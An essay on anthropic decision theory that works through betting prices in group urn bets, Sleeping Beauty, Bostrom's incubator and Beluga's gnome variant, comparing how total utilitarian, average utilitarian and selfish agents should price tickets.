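The group gains $12 if the urn is mostly green and loses $52 if it is mostly red. Before anyone draws a ball, accepting the bet is therefore worth ½ × $12 − ½ × $52 = −$20, so the group agrees to refuse. Someone who then draws a green ball thinks the urn is 90% likely to be mostly green. If she assumes that the others will do as she does, accepting is worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60. So the group would have wanted to be paid at least $20 to take the bet, while a person with a green ball would let the group pay up to $5.60 for it.

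Neal accepts the 90% but not the $5.60. A person with a green ball can stop the bet on her own, but she can't make it happen on her own. What her acceptance is worth depends on the probability *p* that each of the others accepts. If their choices are independent, it is worth

0.9 × $12 × *p*¹⁷ − 0.1 × $52 × *p*

After an agreement to refuse, *p* should be close to zero, which makes the value of accepting close to zero too. She therefore has no reason to break the agreement. Accepting is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 0.955.

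Neal also considers the bet with wins and losses reversed, so that the group gains $20 on average if everyone with a green ball accepts. The average gain rises slightly, to $21.09, if each of them instead accepts with probability 0.9553. This is because two people are more likely than 18 to all accept, and the group wins money when only two people have green balls. Someone with a green ball who expects the others to follow this plan is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so again she has no reason to depart from it. Neal admits some disappointment that the theory also gives her no positive reason to follow it.

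This is a good answer to the claim that updating must lead a group to break its agreement. But it leaves a lot to the agreement itself. In the original bet, refusing is only one of three plans that a causal agent would go along with if she expected it of the others:

- If everyone always refuses, the group gets nothing.
- If everyone always accepts, it loses $20 on average.
- If everyone accepts with probability 0.9553, it loses $21.09.

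Causal agents who thought they might be simulations also had the problem that several policies were acceptable. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) proves a general version of the result for a single forgetful player. In the case of Neal's group, asking which policy they would commit to identifies the best of the three.

It matters here that they commit together. If the other nineteen are certain to accept, one person who commits to refusing raises the average loss from $20 to $22.80. Her refusal has an effect only when she draws a green ball, and then it usually blocks a winning bet. A causal agent who expected the others to accept would therefore rewrite herself to accept as well. In Yudkowsky's version she could rewrite herself before anyone copied her, as in Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma. With twenty separate people, asking how each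 would rewrite herself gives the commitment price only if each expects the others to rewrite themselves too.

Critics in the comments argued that Neal had solved an easier problem. Ape in the coat, whose post on the dilemma had prompted Neal's, thought that the group's bet depends on whether anyone draws a green ball, not on whether a particular person does. Someone always draws one, so for this bet the two urns stay equally likely. In practice, this is the same repair as skipping the update. Neal replied that the 90% is ordinary probability theory, and that someone with a green ball who could force the others to accept would be right to do so. That is true if she alone has this power, like the outsider who opens one door. If everyone with a green ball had this power and used it, the group would again lose $20.

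Yudkowsky had suggested a $50 penalty for conflicting answers. This doesn't weaken Neal's case, since it gives someone who expects the others to refuse another reason to refuse. Letting the bet go ahead if even one person with a green ball accepts weakens it more. Someone who trusts the others to refuse can then bring about the bet by herself, and by her updated probabilities that is worth the full $5.60, so the agreement to refuse no longer holds.

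The group can again gain by randomising. If each person with a green ball accepts with a probability of about 4.5%, the group gains $1.09 on average, because somebody is much more likely to accept when 18 people have green balls than when two do. At that probability each of them is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so the plan is stable. But they must randomise independently. If they can't randomise and must all act alike, the best they can do is refuse, and a causal agent who updates would abandon that plan as soon as she drew a green ball.

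Neal doesn't think we should worry much about people who must all act alike. Real people with the same information often choose differently, and nobody has much reason to run the same program twice on the same input. This is a fair objection to treating twenty strangers as one agent, but it doesn't address the linked decisions that make Yudkowsky's case difficult. An evidential agent who is certain that the others will match her still values the bet at $5.60, and she will accept it unless she skips the update or claims only a share of the result.

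## Bets offered to people the coin created

The people in the group bets could agree on a policy before the toss. One person can make the same kind of agreement with her own later selves, even if she won't know how many there are. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga published in 2000, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whichever way it lands, and again on Tuesday only if it lands tails. Before the Tuesday waking, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday. Beauty knows all this on Sunday, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is.

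### What Beauty would commit to on Sunday

Armstrong turns the problem into a bet. Each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a ticket for *x* that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Nothing distinguishes one waking from the other, so on tails she buys either two tickets or none.

Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit herself to a later decision unless her later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Beauty remembers Sunday on both wakings, so on Sunday she can bind her decisions on both, perhaps by leaving money in escrow or by changing how she makes decisions. On Monday she can't bind herself for Tuesday, because the drug would make her forget the commitment. A causal Beauty who rewrites herself on Sunday arrives at the same price as one who commits, since both wakings come after the change and inherit it.

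Her price depends on what she values. If she gives all her winnings to a charity, two tickets do twice as much good or harm as one. Her calculation is then the same as that of the total utilitarians who were offered tickets in the group bet, so she would commit to paying up to 2/3 of a dollar, or about 67 cents. Her price is also the same if she is a total utilitarian who treats each waking as a separate person with her own ticket and adds up how well they do.

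If she averages over her wakings instead, a tails result with two winning tickets is no better than one with a single winning ticket:

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*

Her price is now 50 cents. Adding her winnings seems natural when the money goes into a bank account she can use later, but less so when the prize is a pleasure she enjoys and then forgets. Armstrong doubts that Monday's Beauty would necessarily give up a chocolate so that Tuesday's Beauty could have three.

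Both prices assume that utility is linear in money. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) has Beauty maximise the growth rate of her wealth instead, and finds that her bets before sleeping and on waking then agree. Maximising growth amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. A Beauty who does this and keeps her winnings pays about 66.5 cents for the ticket if she owns $100, but 50 cents if she owns $1. So if she refuses to pay more than 50 cents, a seller can't tell whether she averages over her wakings or has little money.

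A commitment also protects Beauty when the payoffs from separate wakings don't simply add together. *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz, 2025) describes a pair of bets. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails. On each waking, she may then say "deal". On heads, saying it costs her $9. On tails, it earns her $6 in total, but only if she says it on both wakings.

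Suppose she gives tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes and is sure she would say the same thing on the other waking. She then values the deal at ⅔ × $6 − ⅓ × $9 = $1, so she accepts. Together the two bets lose her $1 whichever way the coin landed. On Sunday she would have valued the second bet at ½ × $6 − ½ × $9 = −$1.50 and bound herself to refuse it. A causal agent who uses a probability of 2/3 correctly prices Armstrong's tickets, which pay on each waking, but overvalues a prize that she can win only once.

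### What she would plan to believe

Schwarz asks which beliefs Beauty should plan on Sunday to wake up with, if she wants them to be accurate. We can measure the inaccuracy of her belief by its squared error. If she wakes with probability *t* for tails, the error is *t*² on heads and (1 − *t*)² on tails. But on tails she holds the belief twice, so she has to decide how to combine the two errors:

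Averaging: ½*t*² + ½(1 − *t*)², which is smallest at *t* = 1/2

Adding: ½*t*² + ½ × 2(1 − *t*)², which is smallest at *t* = 2/3

The choice between adding and averaging therefore affects her planned beliefs in the same way as it affects her ticket price.

Schwarz thinks she should average the errors rather than add them, and supports this with the case of Fred, whom a machine scans and destroys while he sleeps. It recreates him on one moon if a coin lands heads and on two if it lands tails. If Fred added the errors, he would go to sleep giving tails a probability of one half and wake up giving it two thirds, although he had learned nothing unexpected. Adding would also make someone undecided about the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics steadily surer of it, because on that reading people split all the time. If accuracy scores are positive, adding them also implies that splitting into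 many badly mistaken people is better than remaining one well-informed person.

These are good reasons to average the accuracy of beliefs, but they don't show that Beauty should average the value of her tickets. A Beauty who wakes with even odds and wants to help a charity should still pay up to 67 cents if she counts both tickets on tails. If she reasons causally and counts only one, she pays at most 50 cents and turns down tickets that Sunday's Beauty would have wanted her to buy. Schwarz accepts that a causal Beauty with even odds can be exploited, and attributes this to her losing information.

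Schwarz also thinks that Beauty's evidence on waking, taken by itself, supports tails to degree 2/3. He keeps her credence in tails at 1/2 because he thinks her earlier beliefs should still count, a reason that applies only to someone who had earlier beliefs.

### Taking Sunday away

In Bostrom's incubator, a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. It creates one person if the coin lands heads and two, in separate but identical rooms, if it lands tails. Each person can buy the same ticket as Beauty but can't find out whether anyone else exists.

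Nobody with a stake in the bet existed before the toss, so nobody could have committed to a price. Nesov's agent never committed either, but she was alive before the toss, so we could ask what she wanted then and how likely she thought heads was. A person created by the incubator had no earlier wishes or probabilities. She could decide now how to bet on future coins, but no future coin can determine whether she is created.

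Rewriting herself doesn't help her either. She can't do it until she exists, and by then the coin has landed and, if it landed tails, the machine has made the other person separately. She is like the agent in Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma who missed the chance to change herself before someone copied her. Any change she makes affects only her own later choices, so if she is a causal agent, she has no reason to change her betting price.

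That price depends on the probability she gives to tails. If it is 2/3, a causal total utilitarian pays up to 67 cents for her own ticket. A causal average utilitarian reasons that on tails her ticket raises the average by only half of what she wins:

⅓ × (−*x*) + ⅔ × ½(1 − *x*) = 0

The average utilitarian's price is 50 cents. Her price and the total utilitarian's both match what Beauty would have chosen on Sunday. But if they give tails a probability of only one half, the total utilitarian pays 50 cents and the average utilitarian pays 33 cents.

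A causal agent would therefore not need an earlier self if she were entitled to the higher probability. That probability is harder to defend in the incubator than for Beauty. In assessing Beauty's evidence, Schwarz starts with four equally likely combinations of coin and day, and rules out heads on Tuesday because Beauty is awake. Beauty would be asleep on that Tuesday, whereas Fred doesn't exist on the second moon if the coin lands heads, and Schwarz thinks Fred's evidence arguably supports only even odds. The incubator likewise makes no second person on heads. *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* also treats the two problems as quite different, and denies that Elga's proof for Beauty works in the incubator.

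### Borrowing an ancestor

Armstrong tries to find the price without settling what the created people should believe. He uses a principle he calls "irrelevant outside details". If identical agents face identical choices in two problems, with the same probabilities and consequences, they should decide alike, however the problems came about.

He motivates it by imagining that Beauty is given another drug on Monday, which erases all her memories from before that day but not her preferences, knowledge or way of deciding. Someone offers, for a fee, to restore the memories while she decides about the ticket. Armstrong thinks she shouldn't pay, because nothing she could remember would change which choice is better. If her memories of Sunday don't matter to her decision, perhaps it also doesn't matter whether there was a Sunday.

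We can then imagine that the incubator people have an ancestor who exists before the toss and shares their values, and that the machine makes one or two copies of her. She is in the same position as Beauty on Sunday, so she would commit her copies to paying up to 67 cents if she adds their welfare, or 50 cents if she averages it. By Armstrong's principle, people with no ancestor should pay the same.

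The argument is weakest where it calls the agents identical. Suppose Beauty supports a charity, reasons causally and assigns tails a probability of one half on waking. She would then pay only 50 cents for a ticket, so on Sunday she changes how she decides so that she will pay up to 67. The second drug erases her memory of the change, but she still decides in the new way and buys a ticket at 60 cents. If the incubator creates a woman with Beauty's original way of deciding, that woman refuses the same ticket. The two women face the same choice, but they aren't identical agents, because only one of them has an earlier self who made the change.

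Armstrong's principle therefore supports the second woman paying 60 cents only if we already assume that she should decide as an ancestor would have wanted. Leong raises much the same question about the mugging. But the second woman has less reason to object than the person Omega asks to pay. She hasn't learned that the coin went against her, and for all she knows there are two of her and her charity will miss out on 80 cents if she declines. Someone who refuses to pay Omega because she counts only possibilities still open to her could consistently buy the ticket.

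Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory III* (2011) gives two earlier versions of the principle. Under the first, another copy of the agents, with the same information and preferences, would never give up anything of value to change their decisions. This version lets us add an outside copy to the incubator as the planner. Armstrong acknowledged that some readers might find it too strong, because an extra copy could make a difference in problems about how many observers exist.

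In the second version, identical agents should decide as if they were one agent controlling all their choices. This avoids the extra copy, and Armstrong thought it might be more intuitive. But it gives a price of 67 cents only if the combined agent keeps even odds. If each person first raises her probability of tails to 2/3 and then decides for everyone, she counts the second ticket twice and pays 80 cents. The imaginary ancestor kept even odds because she lived before the toss, so without her we have to specify the odds separately.

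### A maker who wants what they want

In another proposal, from a discussion on LessWrong, the part of the incubator that designs the people is benevolent towards them and can build in a maximum price they will pay for the ticket, without knowing how the coin will land. If the people are total utilitarians, it compares a loss of *x* on heads with two gains of 1 − *x* on tails and sets the maximum at 67 cents. If they are average utilitarians, it sets the maximum at 50 cents.

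Unlike the ancestor, this maker doesn't have to become the people who bet. The maker is like the programmer who wants her AI to pay Omega, but Leong's objection to the argument from that case is much weaker here, because neither the maker nor the people know how the coin landed. The people could claim to have learned only that they exist, and the maker knew in advance that somebody would.

A person who thinks her own existence makes tails more likely might still say that she knows more than her maker did. If she is a causal total utilitarian, she would still agree with the maker's price of 67 cents, because she gives tails a higher probability but counts only her own ticket. An evidential total utilitarian who gives tails the same higher probability and counts both tickets would disagree with the maker and pay up to 80 cents, like the people in the group bet who counted the second buyer twice.

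The maker also has to act without knowing how the coin landed, or it can't stand in for an earlier self. If it looked at the coin first, it would make people willing to pay up to $1 after tails and nothing after heads, and they could infer the result from their own willingness to pay.

### Agreeing without a planner

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory lets the created people coordinate for themselves. He defines a linking between two agents' decisions as a restriction on the combinations of choices they could make. A linking is self-confirming if believing in it leads the agents to decisions that make it true.

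If two identical people believe that they will choose the same thing, they reason from this belief in the same way and do choose the same thing, so the belief is self-confirming. If they believed instead that they would choose opposite things, they would still reason in the same way and choose the same thing, so the belief would be false.

An agent who follows Armstrong's theory assumes that her decision is linked to that of any other agent who would assume the same, and their shared assumption makes the link real. She then maximises expected utility given this link, using the probabilities that an outsider would give the coin. In the incubator, two total utilitarians therefore treat heads and tails as equally likely and count two tickets if the coin lands tails, so each pays up to 67 cents for a ticket. Two average utilitarians each pay up to 50 cents.

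The theory also covers people who aren't quite identical. Suppose each incubator person wants to raise money for the same cause but has an independent 50% chance of liking the ticket's colour, which makes it worth 5 cents more to her. They can treat their decisions as linked if the ticket costs less than 66.7 cents, when both will buy, or more than 71.7 cents, when both will refuse. Between those prices, believing that they would choose alike could lead the one who likes the colour to buy and the other to refuse, so the belief isn't self-confirming. Without that belief, neither buys.

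This comes closer to giving a living person a reason of her own than the ancestor or the maker does, because she adopts the linking now. But self-confirmation alone doesn't determine a price. As Armstrong notes, causal agents can also be seen as adopting a linking, one on which everyone else decides independently, and it too comes true if everyone believes it. To prefer the cooperative linking, we have to compare how well people do under each, and that comparison uses the outsider's even odds.

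Armstrong illustrates this with an imaginary brand that forces everyone who bears it to cooperate with everyone else who bears it. A causal agent who already exists wouldn't take the brand, because taking it doesn't cause anyone else to cooperate, but a common ancestor would want all her descendants to have it. The reason to start using the theory therefore depends again on the ancestor's point of view. Armstrong claims only that people who follow the theory can make certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory. When people differ in more than the colour of a ticket, they also need an agreed way to divide those gains, which he leaves open.

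### How many others count

With *n* people on tails instead of two, a total utilitarian pays up to *n*/(*n* + 1) dollars, while someone who averages over the created people still pays 50 cents. Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher is an extreme case of the total utilitarian's price. Physics leaves two theories equally likely, but one describes a universe with a trillion trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher would bet on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one, even against experimental evidence.

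Armstrong supposes that the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one contains a trillion trillion. If they are total utilitarians, he thinks they should accept these odds, because all of them win together in the large universe. Their bets then reflect how much is at stake in each universe, and they need not think the large one is more likely. He finds this no stranger than any other case where an expected utility maximiser accepts a small chance of an enormous gain.

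The average utilitarian's 50 cents is less stable than it looks, because it assumes that nobody else counts. Suppose *N* other people exist whichever way the coin lands. They take no part in the bet, but she includes them in her average. On tails the population is 2 + *N* and on heads it is 1 + *N*, so her price solves

2(1 − *x*) / (2 + *N*) = *x* / (1 + *N*)

which gives

*x* = 2(1 + *N*) / (4 + 3*N*)

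| Other people who count | Maximum price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.500 |
| 1 | $0.571 |
| 10 | $0.647 |
| 100 | $0.664 |
| No limit | approaches $0.667 |

On tails, the second person doubles the total winnings but barely changes the size of a large population. Someone who averages over everyone on Earth therefore pays almost the same price as a total utilitarian. The price is 50 cents only if the world is otherwise empty or the bettor averages over just the people the machine made.

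She may not know how many others there are. If she thinks *N* is equally likely to be 0 or 10, her price is about 52 cents, much closer to her price when *N* is 0 than to the 65 cents she would pay when *N* is 10. A dollar changes the average more when there are fewer people, so the smaller population gets most of the weight in her calculation.

The same feature can make an average utilitarian seem to expect disaster. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving, and there will be a trillion people in total if it does and 100 billion if it doesn't. She can choose between a ticket that pays her $1 if humanity survives and one that pays her $1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. The two events are equally likely, but the coin ticket is worth 5.5 times as much to her because half of its possible payouts fall in the small population. Armstrong points out that a total utilitarian who chose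 this way would seem to fear extinction, whereas the average utilitarian's choice comes only from how she values welfare.

### Whose values the planner has

The imaginary ancestor and the benevolent maker both take their values from the people who will bet. A real maker might have different values. A total utilitarian engineer who built average utilitarians would want them to pay 60 cents for a ticket, but they would think it overpriced. When we ask what they should pay, we go by their values, not hers. Imagining a planner therefore adds only the even odds and the power to choose for everyone at once.

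Beauty's case is different because Beauty on Sunday has her own values, which might conflict with those of the person who wakes. Armstrong's commitment principle rules out that conflict by requiring the later self to have the same preferences. In the incubator there is no earlier person to disagree, so using the created people's values in place of the planner's can seem harmless.

But this works only if their values cover outcomes in which they don't exist. Suppose the machine holds two designs, one for each room, and on heads it picks one of them at random. A total utilitarian made from the first design cares what happens to the person in the second room even in outcomes where she herself is never made. Now suppose someone else cares equally about everyone in any world where she exists, and not at all about a world without her. In every situation she could find herself in, she ranks the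 outcomes exactly as the total utilitarian does.

A planner who adopted her values would leave out the quarter of cases where the coin lands heads and the machine picks the other design:

¼ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 0

Her price is 80 cents, which is what a planner with her values would choose in advance. For a total utilitarian, the same figure came from counting the second ticket twice. At 75 cents, her planner would value her buying at about 6 cents, while a total utilitarian planner would expect to lose 12.5 cents.

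If people made from both designs all had such values, no maker could fully share all their aims. When the machine makes only one of them, her loss matters by her own values but not by those of the person it didn't make. This problem doesn't arise if they are all total utilitarians or all average utilitarians, because they then agree about how good each outcome is, including outcomes in which some of them don't exist.

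## What a selfish person created by the coin should pay

A selfish person, in the sense used here, cares only about her own money. If the incubator creates two selfish people, they want different things even though they are identical. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists in different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They describe their values in the same words, but "my" refers to a different country for each, so they disagree about which outcomes are better.

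The machine with two designs makes two people, Jack and Roger, on tails, and only one of them, picked at random, on heads. Neither can find out his name or whether the other exists, and each can buy the usual ticket for *x*. If they are selfish, the benevolent maker is a problem, because nobody can have both Jack's values and Roger's. Beluga's *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, the LessWrong post that proposed the maker, therefore looks for another substitute.

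The maker could try to compromise by adding or averaging the copies' winnings. Adding gives the total utilitarian's price of 67 cents and averaging gives the average utilitarian's 50 cents, but Jack cares about neither the sum nor the average. An imaginary ancestor couldn't bind selfish copies either, because they don't all share her preferences.

### The likeness to average utilitarianism

Armstrong originally argued that selfish people should pay 50 cents. According to Beluga, he based this on an analogy between selfish people and average utilitarians. If the machine makes two people and each receives a dollar, a total utilitarian counts a gain of two dollars, while an average utilitarian and a selfish person each count a gain of one. With the ticket, the latter two both lose *x* on heads and gain 1 − *x* on tails, so it seems they should pay the same price.

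Beluga objects that replacing everyone's average utilitarianism with selfishness can change how people value worlds without them, even though it doesn't change how they value the worlds they live in. With probability one quarter, the coin lands heads and the machine makes only Roger. An average utilitarian made from Jack's design would mind Roger losing money in that world, but a selfish Jack wouldn't. Armstrong acknowledged the point in the comments.

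This matters to an updateless agent, whose policy also has results in worlds where she doesn't exist. An agent who updates has already ruled those worlds out, so her price depends only on how likely she thinks tails is. She counts only her own ticket, so she pays 67 cents if her probability of tails is 2/3 and 50 cents if it is 1/2. Beluga therefore considers the selfish person's bet the most sensible way to turn the question "how likely is tails?" into a decision.

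Philosophers disagree about that probability too. Under the self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom favours here, you keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, which Olum defends, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the people who might exist, so the probability of tails is 2/3.

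### A gnome in each cell

Beluga tries to find the selfish price without deciding between these assumptions, by adding an adviser who exists whichever way the coin lands:

1. Before the toss, a gnome sits in each of the two cells. Like the people who may appear there, the gnomes don't know which cell is which.
2. The machine tosses the coin and puts a person in one cell or in both.
3. A gnome that finds a person in its cell tells her the most she should pay for a ticket.
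4. Each gnome cares only about the money in its own cell. Nobody can leave, and only the ticket can change how much money is there.
5. Each gnome asks before the toss what advice it would commit to giving.

A gnome has a one in four chance of an empty cell, which happens only on heads. It has a one in four chance of a person on heads and a one in two chance of a person on tails. Advising her to buy is therefore worth

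¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x*

This is zero when *x* = 2/3, so the gnome would commit to advising her to pay up to 67 cents.

The gnome would give the same advice if it waited until it saw the person in its cell. A person is twice as likely to appear there on tails as on heads, so by Bayes' rule her arrival raises the gnome's probability of tails to 2/3. The ticket is then worth 2/3 − *x*. Updating doesn't make this gnome want to abandon its plan, as it did for people in the group bets. The gnome also doesn't need to consider whether the other gnome will give the same advice, because that can't affect the money in its own cell.

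In Beluga's first version, the gnome had no aims and adopted those of whoever appeared. That works for selfish people, but a gnome that became a total utilitarian on seeing a person would recommend paying up to 80 cents, because it would count the second ticket twice. Beluga later gave the gnomes fixed aims to avoid this.

The gnome can view the bet from before the toss, which the created person can't do. She seems to have a good reason to take its advice, because she knows nothing about the coin that it doesn't and they both want more money in the cell.

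### What the gnome in the empty cell wants

Armstrong doubted that adding gnomes leaves the problem unchanged. He asked Beluga to consider a heads world with one, two or fifty gnomes and a tails world with two. Suppose there are *n* gnomes on heads, each in its own cell, and each gnome gives the coin even odds. On heads, a gnome has a one in *n* chance of finding the person in its cell, so its price solves

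½ × (1/*n*) × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = 0

which gives *x* = *n*/(*n* + 1). This is 50 cents with one gnome, 67 cents with two and 98 cents with fifty, although the people face the same bet in every case.

Beluga replied that adding gnomes is pointless if their number depends on the coin, since they are then in the same position as the people. Such a gnome must decide whether its existence is evidence about how the coin landed. The formula assumes that it isn't. If the gnome instead set the odds of heads to tails at *n* to 2, matching the number of gnomes in each world, its price would be 67 cents whatever *n* is. The number of gnomes doesn't matter if it is the same on heads and tails. With ten cells and ten gnomes, a gnome has a one in ten chance of seeing a person on heads and a two in ten chance on tails, which again gives a price of 67 cents.

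I think Armstrong's other variations are more serious, because they keep two gnomes in each world and change only what a gnome wants if its cell stays empty. Let *w* be the weight it then gives to the money of the person in the other cell. Its price solves

¼ × (−*x*) + ¼ × *w* × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = 0

which gives *x* = 2/(3 + *w*).

| What a gnome wants if its cell stays empty | *w* | Maximum price |
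|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0.67 |
| The other person to gain money | 1 | $0.50 |
| The other person to lose money | −1 | $1.00 |

Nobody ever meets the gnome in the empty cell, and in all three cases a gnome that does meet a person wants exactly what she wants. Yet the price varies from 50 cents to a dollar. Beluga accepted that it isn't enough for the gnome to share the person's aims when she exists, and proposed that a selfish person should follow its advice if two conditions hold:

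- If she exists, the gnome values outcomes as she does.
- If she doesn't exist, the gnome values all outcomes equally.

The value assigned to her not existing can be any constant, because it adds the same amount to the expected values of buying and refusing and so cancels out.

Only the first row of the table meets the second condition, so the price is 67 cents. But that condition assumes that a selfish person doesn't care what happens in worlds without her. If Jack would regard Roger as himself in a world where the machine made only Roger, then the gnome in the second row has Jack's values and Jack should pay 50 cents. So the procedure determines what a selfish person should pay once we know her *w*, but not what her *w* should be.

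Armstrong also suspected that having the same number of gnomes in both worlds affected the result. He imagined a machine that always makes two people but cancels the second person's ticket on heads. Average utilitarians would then pay 67 cents instead of 50. Beluga answered that the price changes because the extra person counts in the average, whereas the gnomes don't. That seems right, which leaves the empty cell as the source of the disagreement.

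### Two kinds of selfishness

In the 2017 version of his paper, Armstrong no longer gives a single price for selfish people. He distinguishes two kinds of selfishness, based on two accounts of what makes someone the same person. A physically selfish Jack cares only about Jack, so a world with Roger alone has no value to him. A psychologically selfish Jack also ignores Roger when both of them exist, but if the machine makes only one person, he cares about that person even if it is Roger.

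| What the machine makes | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish Jack | Psychologically selfish Jack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack alone, on heads | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Roger alone, on heads | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Both, on tails | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected value | | 1 − 3*x*/2 | ½ − *x* | ½ − 3*x*/4 | ½ − *x* |
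| Maximum price | | $0.67 | $0.50 | $0.67 | $0.50 |

The physically selfish Jack has the same values as Beluga's gnome, and the psychologically selfish Jack has the same values as a gnome with *w* = 1. Armstrong originally likened selfishness to average utilitarianism, and this comparison therefore holds for only one of the two kinds.

Armstrong gets from this table to a decision with a principle he calls "irrelevant inside details". If two problems have the same setup, the same possible combinations of linked decisions and the same utilities for each agent under each combination, the agents should decide the same way in both. The psychologically selfish agent's column matches the average utilitarian's, so those two pay the same price. The physically selfish agent's expected value is always half the total utilitarian's, so those two also pay the same price, because halving all the stakes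 doesn't change which price is best. A causal theorist might object that the principle assumes linked decisions. Armstrong suggests thinking of it as a deal that every selfish agent would want everyone to keep.

The factor of one half does matter to someone with mixed values. If she gives equal weight to psychological selfishness and total utilitarianism, her price is 60 cents. If she gives equal weight to psychological and physical selfishness, her price is about 57 cents, because physical selfishness pulls it towards 67 cents only half as strongly as total utilitarianism does.

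In Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher problem, the two kinds of selfishness can lead to very different bets. Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher would bet at even odds on the universe with a trillion trillion philosophers, because he would win only one prize there. This is true if he is psychologically selfish. But if he is physically selfish, and the small universe contains just one of those trillion trillion philosophers, chosen at random, he has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of existing there. Almost all the money he cares about is then at stake in the large universe, so he bets on it at a trillion trillion to one. Beluga recognised that the gnomes' advice has this consequence, but didn't consider it a strong objection.

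### Altruism mixed with hatred

Armstrong had another argument for 50 cents. He sometimes models a selfish person as halfway between a total utilitarian and a hater, who values her own money minus the other person's. On tails, both people buy or both refuse, so the hater's gain and the other person's cancel out. On heads she simply loses *x*:

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 0 = −½*x*

She therefore won't pay anything. A total utilitarian values the ticket at 1 − 3*x*/2. The average of her valuation and the utilitarian's is ½ − *x*, which gives a price of 50 cents. In his paper, Armstrong still describes psychological selfishness as a 50–50 mixture of this kind.

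Beluga replied that we must also say what the hater wants in worlds where she doesn't exist. In Armstrong's calculation, a hating Jack loses *x* on heads even if the machine made only Roger. But if Jack hates Roger whether or not he himself exists, he should be pleased that Roger has lost money:

¼ × (−*x*) + ¼ × *x* + ½ × 0 = 0

The hater is now indifferent to the ticket at every price, and the average of its value to him and its value to the total utilitarian is ½ − ¾*x*, which is zero at 67 cents. We could instead make the hater indifferent to worlds without him, so that the ticket is worth −¼*x* to him. To get a selfish person, we would then have to mix him with an altruist who is also indifferent to worlds without her, like the one who would pay 80 cents for a ticket. The average is again ½ − ¾*x*.

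So the mixture gives 50 cents only if the hater already treats whoever exists on heads as herself. Psychological and physical selfishness differ over that assumption, so we can't use the argument to choose between them.

### Learning one's name

A selfish person who doesn't know her name might not want to identify with anyone in particular. She might say she cares about her own happiness, averaged over everyone in her world who could be her, given what she knows. This seems reasonable and gives a price of 50 cents. On heads there is one such person, who loses *x*, and on tails there are two, who each gain 1 − *x*, so the average is a loss of *x* on heads and a gain of 1 − *x* on tails.

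A participant in a LessWrong discussion with Armstrong pointed out that the selfish person's price rises to 67 cents when she learns her name, whether she is Jack or Roger. If she is Jack, for example, she stops caring about a world with only Roger, so heads now carries a weight of one quarter, while tails still carries one half.

She therefore refuses a ticket at 55 cents while knowing she would want it once she learned her name, whichever name it was. This breaks the principle Schwarz defended, that if you prefer one option given every possible answer to a question, you should prefer it without knowing the answer. The name also seems irrelevant to the bet, since the ticket pays Jack and Roger the same.

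An updateless agent could stick to 50 cents after learning her name because that was her policy, just as she pays Omega after losing the toss. But in the mugging, she accepts a loss on tails for a larger gain on heads, whereas here nobody gains from sticking to the policy. Judged from before the toss, buying at 55 cents is worth ¼ × (−$0.55) + ½ × $0.45, or about 9 cents, to Jack by his own values, and the same to Roger by his. So they both do worse if they both refuse in order to keep to the policy.

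Armstrong thought the averaging rule was at fault and doubted that it was a valid utility function. On heads, the rule gives full weight to an even chance of Jack or Roger before she knows her name, but full weight to only one of them afterwards. If she gave Jack and Roger half the weight each from the start, her price would be 67 cents throughout. Armstrong defends 50 cents in a way that avoids this shift. A psychologically selfish Jack who learns his name still cares about Roger in a world where only Roger exists, so his price stays at 50 cents.

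The other participant replied that the self-sampling assumption also combines even odds with ruling out worlds where you don't exist. Armstrong was willing to call that assumption incoherent. He had given up on assigning probabilities in such problems, partly because doing so led to absurd results.

He also thought one could build a similar puzzle for people who pay 67 cents, by having each ticket pay the other person. A causal Jack who knows his name sees no benefit in buying Roger a dollar. But if Jack takes the linked decisions into account, he knows that on tails Roger will buy a ticket that pays Jack, so he will pay up to 67 cents whether or not he knows his name. The puzzle therefore affects only selfish people who ignore the link.

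### Being told the room

Wei Dai asked Armstrong a related question about the usual incubator, in which the only person created on heads is always in Room 1. Suppose a selfish person learns that she is in Room 1 and is then offered a ticket. Wei Dai's ticket paid on heads, but ours still pays on tails.

Before she hears the news, she can plan what to pay if it comes. Armstrong had her average over the two people on tails. On heads she is certain to be in Room 1 and would lose *x*. On tails there is only an even chance that she is the one in Room 1:

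½ × (−*x*) + ½ × ½ × (1 − *x*) = 0

This gives a planned price of 33 cents. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she no longer averages over the two rooms on tails, and counts only the money in hers:

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = 0

She now wants to pay up to 50 cents. (With Wei Dai's ticket, she plans to pay up to 67 cents and then wants to pay no more than 50.)

Armstrong explained that the news changes what she wants as well as what she believes. Before the news, she cared about two people who might be her, and now she cares about one. Selfish agents therefore have trouble with commitments, because if she sticks to her plan, she acts against her present wishes, and if she abandons it, someone might exploit the change by trading with her before and after the news.

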